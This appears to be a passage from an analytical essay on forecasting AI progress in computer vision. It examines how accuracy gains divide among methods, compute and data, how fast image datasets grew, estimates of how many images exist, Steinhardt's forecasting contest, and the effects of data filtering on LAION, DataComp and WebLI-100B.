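The most likely reason for the drop is that the new images were slightly harder. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate picture. The team built three test sets from the same candidates, which differed in how often workers had selected the pictures:

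| Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

All the pictures had correct labels, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which ones were used for testing. That is about as large as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks after AlexNet. Forecasters can trust the upward trend on this benchmark more than any particular accuracy level, so "90% on ImageNet" is a poor milestone unless the forecast also specifies the test images.

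### A formula for dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate the contributions of methods, computing and data statistically. They collected 124 models that researchers had tested on ImageNet, with the year, accuracy, training compute and number of training images of each. Some had trained only on the standard photographs and others on much larger collections. Apart from a random error, their formula is

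accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and images are given as multiples of the amounts used to train AlexNet, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, too little compute or data can limit accuracy. With the images and methods of 2012, σ(*D*) is 0.86, so even unlimited compute could not raise accuracy above 86%.

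The year appears twice because better methods can help in two ways. A method that saves compute raises *C*, so a network reaches the same accuracy with fewer operations. A method that saves data raises *D*, so it needs fewer images. Starting from AlexNet, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Change | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Ten times as many images | 61.9% |
| Ten times as much compute | 66.4% |
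| Methods from five years later | 73.2% |

Dividing the credit for a combined improvement is harder, because each change's contribution depends on the order in which the changes are made. Ten times the compute adds 5.8 points if it comes first, but 3.6 if the methods of 2017 are already in use. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over all orders. In this example, compute is credited with (5.8 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 4.7 points, and methods with the other 11.4.

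Applied to pairs of well-known networks, the calculation gives these shares:

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change in images |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a large Vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

BiT-L trained on about 240 times as many images as AlexNet, but the extra images account for only an eighth of its advantage. A forecaster who tracked only dataset size would have missed most of the progress. Data accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the later comparisons, where the older network already used fairly good methods.

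### How fast methods improved

In the formula, doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to *C*, and a year of better methods adds 0.159. Better methods therefore halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their models and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

This interval is too wide for long forecasts. Over ten years, the compute required would fall about 10,000-fold if it halved every nine months, but only 28-fold if it halved every 25 months, and about a billionfold if it halved every four months.

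The evidence on data-saving methods is weaker still. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods made each image worth about 1.5 times as much every year, but the interval runs from a third less to nearly four times as much. They concluded that methods mostly saved compute. Their estimates are consistent with that, but don't exclude a substantial saving in images.

The researchers acknowledge that most of the 124 models come from the later years, and that several very different sets of constants fitted them about equally well. They had to assume in advance that extreme constants were unlikely, because otherwise the effect of data sometimes came out unrealistically large. They also assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few models to test for changes. They estimated each model's compute from its design and training time. In their formula, the effect of better methods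 also includes anything else that improved over the years, such as cleaner labels on the larger collections.

An earlier estimate, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in 2020, avoids some of these problems. They retrained 15 published networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. But the halving time depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%, because the early methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

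### Methods that only help at scale

Dividing progress between methods and compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's digit network gave a reason to doubt this. A miniature Vision Transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network performed poorly, although larger ones do very well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption on language models. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer design itself, reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

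They then trained transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gap of about 350-fold between LSTMs and early transformers. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a new rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text together account for 88% of the total gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The new rule could just as well count as progress in data.

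These results are for language, not images, and the 350-fold figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues also did not compare datasets, so their results don't show how much improvements in data contributed. But if image networks behave similarly, some of the gains that Erdil and Besiroglu's formula attributes to better methods may have appeared only because compute was also growing. In that case, a forecast that methods will keep improving at the old rate after compute stops growing would be too optimistic.

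The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage of one recent type of transformer over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as training compute increases, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

### The claim that datasets set the pace

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in 2016, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that good training data might be the main limit on progress in AI. He compared six well-known advances with the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each:

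| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object recognition | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
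| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross inferred that the right algorithm often exists before the data it needs, and that collecting datasets might therefore speed up breakthroughs tenfold. He presented this as a hypothesis, but it became influential, and Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng quoted it in their ImageNet retrospective.

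The comparison measures age in a way that favours datasets. It dates each algorithm from its first publication, even though the program used a later variant, but may date a dataset from its latest version. Watson's text collection counts as one year old because its owners had updated it the year before, yet it included Wikipedia, which started in 2001. GoogLeNet's algorithm counts as 25 years old because convolutional networks date from the 1980s. The algorithm would be two years old, younger than GoogLeNet's dataset, if it were dated from AlexNet, whose success GoogLeNet built on.

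Some of the datasets were also probably not bottlenecks. Deep Blue had a library of 700,000 grandmaster games, but it also depended on special hardware for its search. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of games, and the program produced its own examples by playing them.

A more serious problem is that all six cases are successes. A fair test would also include large datasets that didn't lead to a breakthrough. Tiny Images had 79 million pictures in 2008, about 60 times as many as the ImageNet benchmark, but it led to nothing comparable to AlexNet. Wissner-Gross could reply that he meant high-quality datasets, and that most of the labels in Tiny Images were wrong. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim much less useful for forecasting unless someone can tell beforehand which datasets are good enough.

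ImageNet only partly fits the claim, because AlexNet's rivals had the same photographs and made no comparable advance. Computing could also explain the pattern of ages, because researchers have little reason to assemble a huge dataset before they have the computing power to process it.

Wissner-Gross also forecast that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to complete standardised exams or pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models trained on vast amounts of text have since passed many such exams, so he was right about the importance of data. But those models use a newer architecture, the transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, a year after his essay.

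The researcher Jack Morris made a similar case in 2025, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He ties four breakthroughs to four new sources of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, and transformers used text from the web. Chatbots then learned from people's judgements of their answers, and reasoning models learned from programs that can check answers, such as calculators and compilers. Morris thinks the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and he expects the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, such as video or robots.

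Morris's best evidence is an experiment in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a language model that wasn't a transformer until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. He takes this to mean that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. Such a limit presumably exists, but ImageNet shows that reaching it can take many years, since researchers were still getting better results from the same photographs nine years after AlexNet. Morris also says that each new method "unlocked" its data, so by his own account a forecaster would need to predict the method as well.

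### How many images a person needs

People learn to recognise objects without a billion labelled photographs. A calculation in Hays, in *Big Data*, a lecture that draws on Torralba's work, estimates how many images a child sees in ten years, at three a second for 16 hours a day:

3 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 10 ≈ 630 million

That is about 500 times the size of the ImageNet training set but less than a fifth of Facebook's Instagram collection of 2018. Almost none of these views come with a label. A child also sees the same rooms and faces repeatedly, so the total is closer to the number of samples a network sees in training, including repeats, than to the number of distinct images in its dataset. Counting one view a minute instead of three a second gives 3.5 million, so whether people look more or less efficient than networks can depend on the rate chosen.

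In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) trained networks without labels on 1,301 hours of video and on samples as small as a thousandth of it. About half of the video came from films, and most of the rest came from cameras that children and adults wore on their heads. One method trained the network to guess which five-minute episode a frame came from. The other trained it to give similar descriptions of differently altered versions of the same frame.

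To test a network, Orhan adapted it with 13 labelled photographs of each ImageNet category. His networks reached about 43% accuracy, compared with the 90% he set as the human level. In an earlier study, two people had practised on the same number of photographs per category, and their error rates with five guesses per picture were 5.1% and 12%. GoogLeNet's was 6.8%, so whether it had reached human level in 2014 depends on which person it is compared with.

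He then extended the trend as a straight line against the logarithm of viewing time. One method would need about 900,000 years of video to reach 90%, and the other 1.4 billion years. Doubling the number of labelled photographs cut the estimates to 6,400 and 2.3 million years. These forecasts extend the line at least four orders of magnitude beyond the data, so small changes in its slope greatly change the estimates.

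Two years later, the same researcher reached a very different answer in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023). He used almost four times as much video and trained 78 networks, varying network size and image resolution as well as viewing time. The networks learned by filling in the hidden 80% of each frame. He projected that accuracy would reach 93.6% with 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of video if network size, image resolution and viewing time were all four times the largest he had tried.

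That projection uses the larger number of labelled photographs, about 26 per category. With 13, it falls to 83.5%, below the human level. But the main change from 2021 came from increasing the network's size and the image resolution. When Orhan added only video, keeping the smallest network and lowest resolution, he again got estimates of 1 million to 100 million years. A forecaster who extrapolated from data alone would have concluded that such networks could never reach the human level with a lifetime of experience, though a larger network with sharper images might need only a few years.

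Nobody has enough video from a child's point of view to check this directly. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), the largest such collection, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, about 4% of the hours the projection requires.

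## 2020 to 2024: extrapolating the growth of image datasets

Like Orhan's estimates of viewing time, forecasts of dataset size depend heavily on the forecaster's choices, especially the choice of which datasets to count.

### Epoch's 55 vision models

The database Epoch's researchers assembled in 2022 had 55 models that classify or generate images. Their training sets ranged from about 2,000 images to 3 billion. The best-fitting line rose by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval: 0.08 to 0.11), which means dataset size grew by 23% a year and doubled every 40 months.

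The slope was 0.11 for the years 1998 to 2016 alone. A few very large image datasets appeared from about 2016, and text and speech datasets showed a similar break around 2014 or 2015. Epoch's researchers thought it was too early to tell whether image datasets would keep growing faster.

A model had to meet one of four conditions to enter the database: a paper with more than 1,000 citations, an improvement on the best previous result, indisputable historical importance, or use in an important setting. These rules exclude most ordinary research. Four of the five datasets from the 1990s in Bornschein and colleagues' sample had fewer than 1,000 images, making them smaller than any in Epoch's database. But the rules don't select the largest datasets, because a famous model may have been trained on an old collection.

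Such reuse flattens the trend. Suppose the largest new collection grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, but two out of three notable models train on ImageNet every year. ImageNet doesn't grow, so a line fitted to all the models has a slope of 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 0.08.

In Epoch's data, a smaller share of models, about a third, used MNIST or ImageNet, but those two datasets may still have determined the trend's slope. The increase from MNIST's 60,000 images in 1998 to the 1.2 million in the first ImageNet competition in 2010 works out to 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, the same as Epoch's figure for 1998 to 2016. The trend may mostly reflect how long researchers took to move from one popular benchmark to the next.

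The database also has a gap between one million and one hundred million images. Epoch's researchers found this puzzling and expected it to be an accident of the small sample. Collections of that size did exist, such as the full ImageNet with 14 million images and Tiny Images with 79 million. The cost of labels may be a better explanation, because few groups could pay people to check tens of millions of images. Once Google and Facebook took their labels from web pages and hashtags, adding images required little extra human work, so they had little reason to stop at 20 or 50 million.

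### The faster trend in text

Text datasets grew much faster. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that they grew by a factor of 1.7 a year (0.22 orders of magnitude), and it later put the factor at 3.7 (0.57 orders of magnitude). Over ten years, the first rate multiplies a dataset's size by about 160 and the second by about 480,000. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which also relies on Epoch's records, reports that language datasets have tripled every year since 2010, or grown about 59,000-fold over ten years.

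The starting date explains part of the difference, because the 2022 estimate went back to 1990. The choice of models matters too. In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers wrote that virtually all notable language models since 2016 had trained on more than 100 million words. Epoch AI's later list has about twenty models from 2017 to 2019 that trained on fewer, most of them on two million or less, and only one such model after 2020. When small datasets disappear from the later years of a list, the trend becomes steeper even if the largest datasets grow no faster. Between OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, for example, the training set grew from 370 billion data points to 36 trillion, a factor of about 2.5 per year.

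Text datasets have almost certainly grown faster than image datasets, but comparing 0.57 with 0.09 exaggerates the difference. Researchers' continued use of ImageNet lowered the image figure, and the disappearance of small datasets probably raised the text figure.

### Two back-tests

A forecaster who applied Epoch's rate of 0.11 to the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs of 2012 would have expected about 12 million images in 2021:

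1.2 million × 10^(0.11 × 9) ≈ 12 million

JFT-3B, the largest image dataset that Epoch's researchers knew of, had 3 billion images, about 250 times as many as forecast. The forecast was already too low for 2018, when it predicted 5.5 million images and Facebook trained on 3.5 billion.

This back-test is not quite fair, because Epoch calculated the rate from data up to 2016. But a forecaster in 2012 could have found the same rate by comparing MNIST with ImageNet. If the forecast was for the size of the dataset that most researchers would use, 12 million was about ten times too high, because the standard ImageNet training set still had 1.28 million images in 2021.

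Suppose that the forecaster had instead waited until 2021 and drawn a line from ImageNet to JFT-3B. It rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Extending it by 3.7 years, from the middle of 2021 to early 2025, gives

3 billion × 10^(0.38 × 3.7) ≈ 75 billion

Wang and colleagues' dataset of 100 billion images appeared in early 2025, so this forecast was only 25% too low. It looks impressive, but a line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit gives no warning of a bad choice of points. Other reasonable choices would have led to very different forecasts:

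| First point | Second point | Growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Forecast for early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet benchmark, 2012 (1.2 million) | JFT-3B, 2021 (3 billion) | 0.38 | 75 billion |
| ImageNet benchmark, 2012 (1.2 million) | Instagram, 2018 (3.5 billion) | 0.58 | 28 trillion |
| Tiny Images, 2008 (79 million) | JFT-3B, 2021 (3 billion) | 0.12 | 8 billion |

The line from ImageNet to JFT-3B is too steep because it joins a typical dataset to one of the largest. The line from Tiny Images to JFT-3B avoids this mistake, but its forecast was too low by a factor of twelve. The first line's forecast of 75 billion images was probably accurate by luck.

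Our World in Data reports that training data of all kinds has doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, which is also about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. This is weak independent evidence for the growth rate of image datasets, because the figure combines words, images and other units, and most of the growth may have come from text.

### How many images are there?

Datasets can't outgrow the number of images that exist. In the first version of their paper, in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that number and the date when training sets would reach it. One of their two estimates covered the most popular platforms:

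1. For YouTube, they counted each second of video as one image and assumed that 10% to 50% of the hours contained usable pictures. This gave 120 to 620 billion images for 2022. (They cite uploads of 500 hours a minute, which would give about 95 to 470 billion, so they seem to have allowed for some growth.)
2. People shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat in 2015. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that this had grown to between 5 and 20 billion, and that people shared each picture 5 to 15 times. This gave 170 billion to 1 trillion distinct images a year.
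3. They assumed that the average internet user produces the same amount every year, scaled the total by the number of users in each past year, and added up the years.

The result was 9.5 trillion images. Their other estimate, based on figures from the market-research firm Rise Above Research, was 1.3 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 4.4 trillion with a 90% interval of 8.1 to 23 trillion. Since a median can't lie outside its own interval, the lower limit is probably a misprint for 0.81 trillion, which would put 4.4 almost exactly halfway between the limits on a logarithmic scale. The stock would then be roughly 270 to 7,700 times the size of JFT-3B.

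Most developers cannot access much of this stock, because pictures on WhatsApp and Snapchat are sent privately. Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate how many of the images were good enough to be useful, because they knew of no reliable way to judge the quality of unlabelled images.

They expected the stock to grow by 8% a year at first and by only 1% a year by 2100. They then projected dataset size in two ways. Continuing the historical trend gave a median exhaustion date of 2046, with a 90% interval of 2037 to 2063. Projecting from training compute gave a median of 2039 and an interval of 2032 to 2050. The second method relied on research on language models, which suggested that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much data. They were less confident in this rule for images, because researchers understood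 the scaling of vision models less well.

The historical projection is hard to reproduce from the growth rates in the paper. Villalobos and colleagues thought image datasets would probably grow by 18% to 31% a year. Even at 31%, a dataset of 3 billion images would not exhaust the stock of 4.4 trillion until 2049, even if nobody uploaded another picture after 2022. The projection presumably allowed for faster growth, since they also wrote that recent very large datasets might be the start of a steeper trend.

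The projected date depends more on the growth rate than on the size of the stock. If datasets kept growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year from 100 billion images in 2025, they would reach the estimated stock in about 2030, sixteen years before the median date in the historical projection.

### The 2024 revision and the dispute over video

The 2024 revision of the paper covers text and gives 2028 as the median date by which language models will have used all public text written by people, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. This could happen a year or two earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal for training efficiency, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

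In the first version, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 4.6 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text existed, and that models would exhaust them in about 2024. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion data points in 2025. If these are tokens, the word fragments that language models process, they equal about 27 trillion words, well above the top of the estimated range. Developers either had more high-quality text than estimated or used text that the estimate excluded, such as lower-quality web pages and text written by other models. Image datasets may likewise outgrow the estimated stock of images.

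The revision treats images and video mainly as possible substitutes for text. To compare them, Villalobos and colleagues needed a rate of exchange. One earlier estimate put the information in an image at three tokens or more, while image networks often use hundreds of tokens to represent one. They took a middle value of about 30. At a couple of trillion photographs a year for ten years, images would be worth a few hundred trillion tokens. (For the number of photographs, they cite the same Rise Above Research forecast as in 2022, when they took from it a figure of only 50 to 200 billion images a year. The lower figure may cover only images that people put online.)

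For video, they again counted one image per second. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of video a year, and they estimated that ten years of it would be equivalent to 100 trillion tokens, although their inputs imply 300 trillion. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, so they put all online video at around a quadrillion tokens. This is similar to the amount of text on the web, and they concluded that adding images and video would not change their forecast much.

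One reader of Epoch's 2022 figures had already called the supply of visual data nearly unbounded, unlike that of good text. Others replied that video is limited too, and that the conclusion would hardly change if all of it were useful instead of 1%. A dataset that grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year makes up that hundredfold difference in just over five years. At Epoch's rate of 0.09, it would take 22 years, so the size of the stock would matter much more.

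"Nearly unbounded" describes what cameras could record better than what people have uploaded. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. By the revision's estimate, a year of continuous recording by all of them would produce about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. But most of that video would show the same rooms and streets, so the number of images would greatly overstate how much a network could learn from them, as with the 350 million windows in Viola and Jones's photographs.

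### Cheap storage and broken trends

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a more general argument against relying on extrapolation. He pointed out that more of the same thing can produce something different in kind. A little uranium does nothing special, for example, but enough of it packed together starts a nuclear reaction. He thought that AI had already gone through several such shifts:

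- Cheap storage made learning from data practical by about 1995. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first such model until 1988. It learned from 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary debates, which would have been difficult to use before the 1980s.
- By about 2015, faster computers and larger datasets had made very deep neural networks practical. These do worse than simpler methods on small datasets but much better on large ones.
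- In 2020 GPT-3 could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so.
- In 2021 researchers trained networks on small mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps, the networks had memorised the training examples but failed on nearly all new ones. After a million steps, they solved almost all of the new ones too.

Steinhardt concluded that pure extrapolation is a self-defeating way to predict the future. The shifts seemed to be coming closer together, and extrapolating that trend implies that other trends will break more often. He did not reject extrapolation altogether, and wrote that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the original data.

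Four shifts are weak evidence that breaks are becoming more frequent, especially since Steinhardt picked them in hindsight. He acknowledged that he might have chosen them selectively and given too much weight to recent events, but offered to bet that more would follow.

His storage example is more convincing for translation than for vision. At about 100 bytes a sentence, IBM's text would have filled nearly thirty of the ten-megabyte drives on sale around 1981. LeCun's 7,291 postal digits take up less than two megabytes, so one drive could have held five copies. Storage would therefore not have stopped a laboratory from training on digits, but labelled examples and a suitable training method were scarcer.

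Some apparent shifts may also come from how researchers score a test. According to Our World in Data, some researchers think a skill can seem to appear suddenly because the measure doesn't detect it until it is almost perfect. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% and then to 95% raises the share of problems it solves from 11% to 35% and then to 60%. A forecaster who could measure accuracy on each step would see steady progress.

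The growth of image datasets after 2014 supports Steinhardt's conclusion better than the storage example does. Nothing in earlier dataset sizes indicated that companies would stop relying on people to check labels. Once they stopped, the largest datasets grew several hundredfold within a few years, and the old trend could no longer be used to predict their size.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

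Steinhardt had also begun to test how well people could forecast AI progress. In August 2021 his research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025, giving a probability for each range of scores.

Two of the benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 asks a program to recognise what happens in short videos. The other used CIFAR-10's small pictures, with slight changes designed to make a program misclassify them. The two language benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. After one year, the results were:

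| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |

The forecasts for vision were wrong by 2 and 4 percentage points, and those for language by 10 and 38. Vision researchers had been publishing results on CIFAR-10 for over a decade, while MATH was new and few models had attempted it, so forecasters had far fewer past results to extrapolate from. Scores on a new benchmark can also rise very quickly. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, they rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

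The result for MATH also depended on when Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematics. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. This makes the size of the error less informative, but the forecasters had still given almost no probability to a score that a model reached that week.

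Weak incentives may have played a part. The prize money was only about $20 per participant per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026 without that limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already higher than three quarters of the range they expected four years later.

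Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next round, for MATH and MMLU only. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, well above the 52% the original forecasters had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022. He judged Hypermind's new MATH forecast better than his own and that of the forecasting site Metaculus, because its range was narrower and still contained the result. But its MMLU forecast was again far too low, so he ranked Hypermind below the other two overall. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

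Steinhardt had looked at the overall trend and listed specific ways models might improve, with a rough gain for each. For MATH, he expected larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. The record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. A forecaster who tracked only the amount of this specialised text would have expected a lower score. Steinhardt said his own mistake about data was to estimate the gain from larger models as if their general training data would stay the same size, forgetting that developers usually increase both together.

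## 2022 to 2026: filtering, one hundred billion images and diminishing returns

A collection of one hundred billion images appeared in early 2025. Its size was close to what one would have predicted by extrapolating the growth from ImageNet to JFT-3B. Its effect on accuracy was harder to predict, because researchers had been finding since 2022 that training on a well-chosen tenth of a collection could produce a better network than training on all of it.

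### LAION-5B and the shrinking of a public collection

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they assembled the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

1. A program searched the archived pages for images with alt-text and identified the language of each text.
2. Other programs downloaded the images and discarded very small files and texts of fewer than five characters.
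3. OpenAI's CLIP measured how similar each image was to its text. The filter dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26.

Filtering reduced more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion image-text pairs. About 2.3 billion had English text and about as many had text in other languages. The program could not identify the language of the rest.

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimated that about 700 million of the images with English text, or roughly 30%, were duplicates. The published figure for this subset therefore overstated the number of distinct images by a factor of about 1.4.

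In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse and about two thousand more suspected ones. LAION took the collection offline, as MIT had done with Tiny Images in 2020. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. It had removed 2,236 links that matched the lists of child-protection organisations, which explains almost none of the difference in size from the original.

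The collection also shrinks on its own, because LAION distributes links to images and some of them stop working every year. A laboratory that downloads the images today gets fewer than one that did so in 2022. The number of images that outside researchers can obtain therefore sometimes falls, which a chart of the largest datasets released so far cannot show.

### A contest to choose the best images

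*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) fixed the network, the training settings and the number of samples seen, and let each team choose the images, whereas researchers usually fix the images and compare training methods. The largest track offered a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl and allowed 12.8 billion samples, enough to see each pair once. A team that kept fewer pairs showed each one to the network more often.

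The organisers tried several filters of their own. One kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Another kept images that resembled ImageNet's photographs, and the best result came from combining the two:

| Data kept | Pairs | Times the network saw each pair | ImageNet accuracy, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3% |
| Highest 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 3.4 | 76.4% |
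| Both filters | 1.4 billion | 9 | 79.2% |

Discarding 89% of the pool raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. OpenAI's CLIP network of the same size, trained with about the same compute, had scored 75.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet was likely to improve because the images were chosen to resemble it, but the average over the contest's 38 tests rose too. In a smaller track with 128 million pairs, the same two filters kept 14 million and raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 29.7%.

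The best share of a raw image pool to keep depends on how long the network will train. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal et al., 2024) found that good images quickly become less useful when a network sees them repeatedly, so with enough compute, adding new images of lower quality gives better results. Developers will therefore probably loosen their filters as training compute grows, unless their raw pools grow too.

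### Pruning and the learning curve

Filtering might also change the shape of the learning curve, on which each halving of the error above the floor requires multiplying the data by a fixed factor. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued that error falls so slowly because most new images are redundant. After a network has seen thousands of ordinary dogs in ordinary poses, it learns very little from another one.

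"Beyond neural scaling laws" (2022) analyses mathematically how well a very simple network learns when its training examples can be ranked by difficulty and some of them discarded. It is best to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce. If the share discarded increases as the collection grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each halving of the error then takes a fixed number of additional images, say another million, instead of ten times as many images as before.

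The results on real photographs were more modest. A ranking method that needed no labels made it possible to discard about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. Most existing methods tested worked poorly on a dataset of that size, and pruning tended to worsen the imbalance between common and rare categories. The experiments supported the idea that many images are redundant, but they didn't show that pruning could produce exponential improvement with billions of images.

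CLIP filters also differ from Sorscher's pruning in that they remove pairs whose text doesn't seem to describe the image, while pruning removes images that are too similar to what the network has already learned. When data is plentiful, pruning favors keeping a correctly captioned image of an unusual subject, but a CLIP filter that has never learned the subject can mistake the pair for a mismatch.

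### One hundred billion pairs

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much networks would gain from larger unfiltered datasets. They removed harmful images, personal information and copies of test images, but did not filter by quality or language. This left one hundred billion image-text pairs, called WebLI-100B, from which they drew random samples of one billion and ten billion. They trained networks of three sizes on each of the three datasets, using one hundred billion training examples each time, counting repeats. Storing the images uncompressed at the training resolution would take about 15 million gigabytes. Disks of that capacity would cost about $380,000 at typical 2025 prices, which a large company could easily afford.

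These are the error rates of the largest network, which had about 600 million parameters:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures), zero-shot | 23.5% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Bird species, ten-shot | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
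| Dollar Street, place of origin, ten-shot | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

In a ten-shot test, the network gets ten labelled photographs of each category. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs from homes around the world, and the task in the last row is to identify where each was taken.

Wang and colleagues tested their largest network on fifteen familiar benchmarks that they call Western-centric, because the pictures and categories mostly reflect Western countries. Increasing the training data from ten billion to one hundred billion pairs improved nine results and worsened six. The published significance test gives p = 0.9, meaning that if the extra data had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about nine times out of ten.

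The extra images may still have helped. The mid-sized network improved on ten of the fifteen tests, including ImageNet, where its error fell from 29.7% to 28.5%. The same kind of significance test on its results alone gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is weak evidence, because it uses only the most favourable of the three networks, but it fits a small, uneven gain better than no gain.

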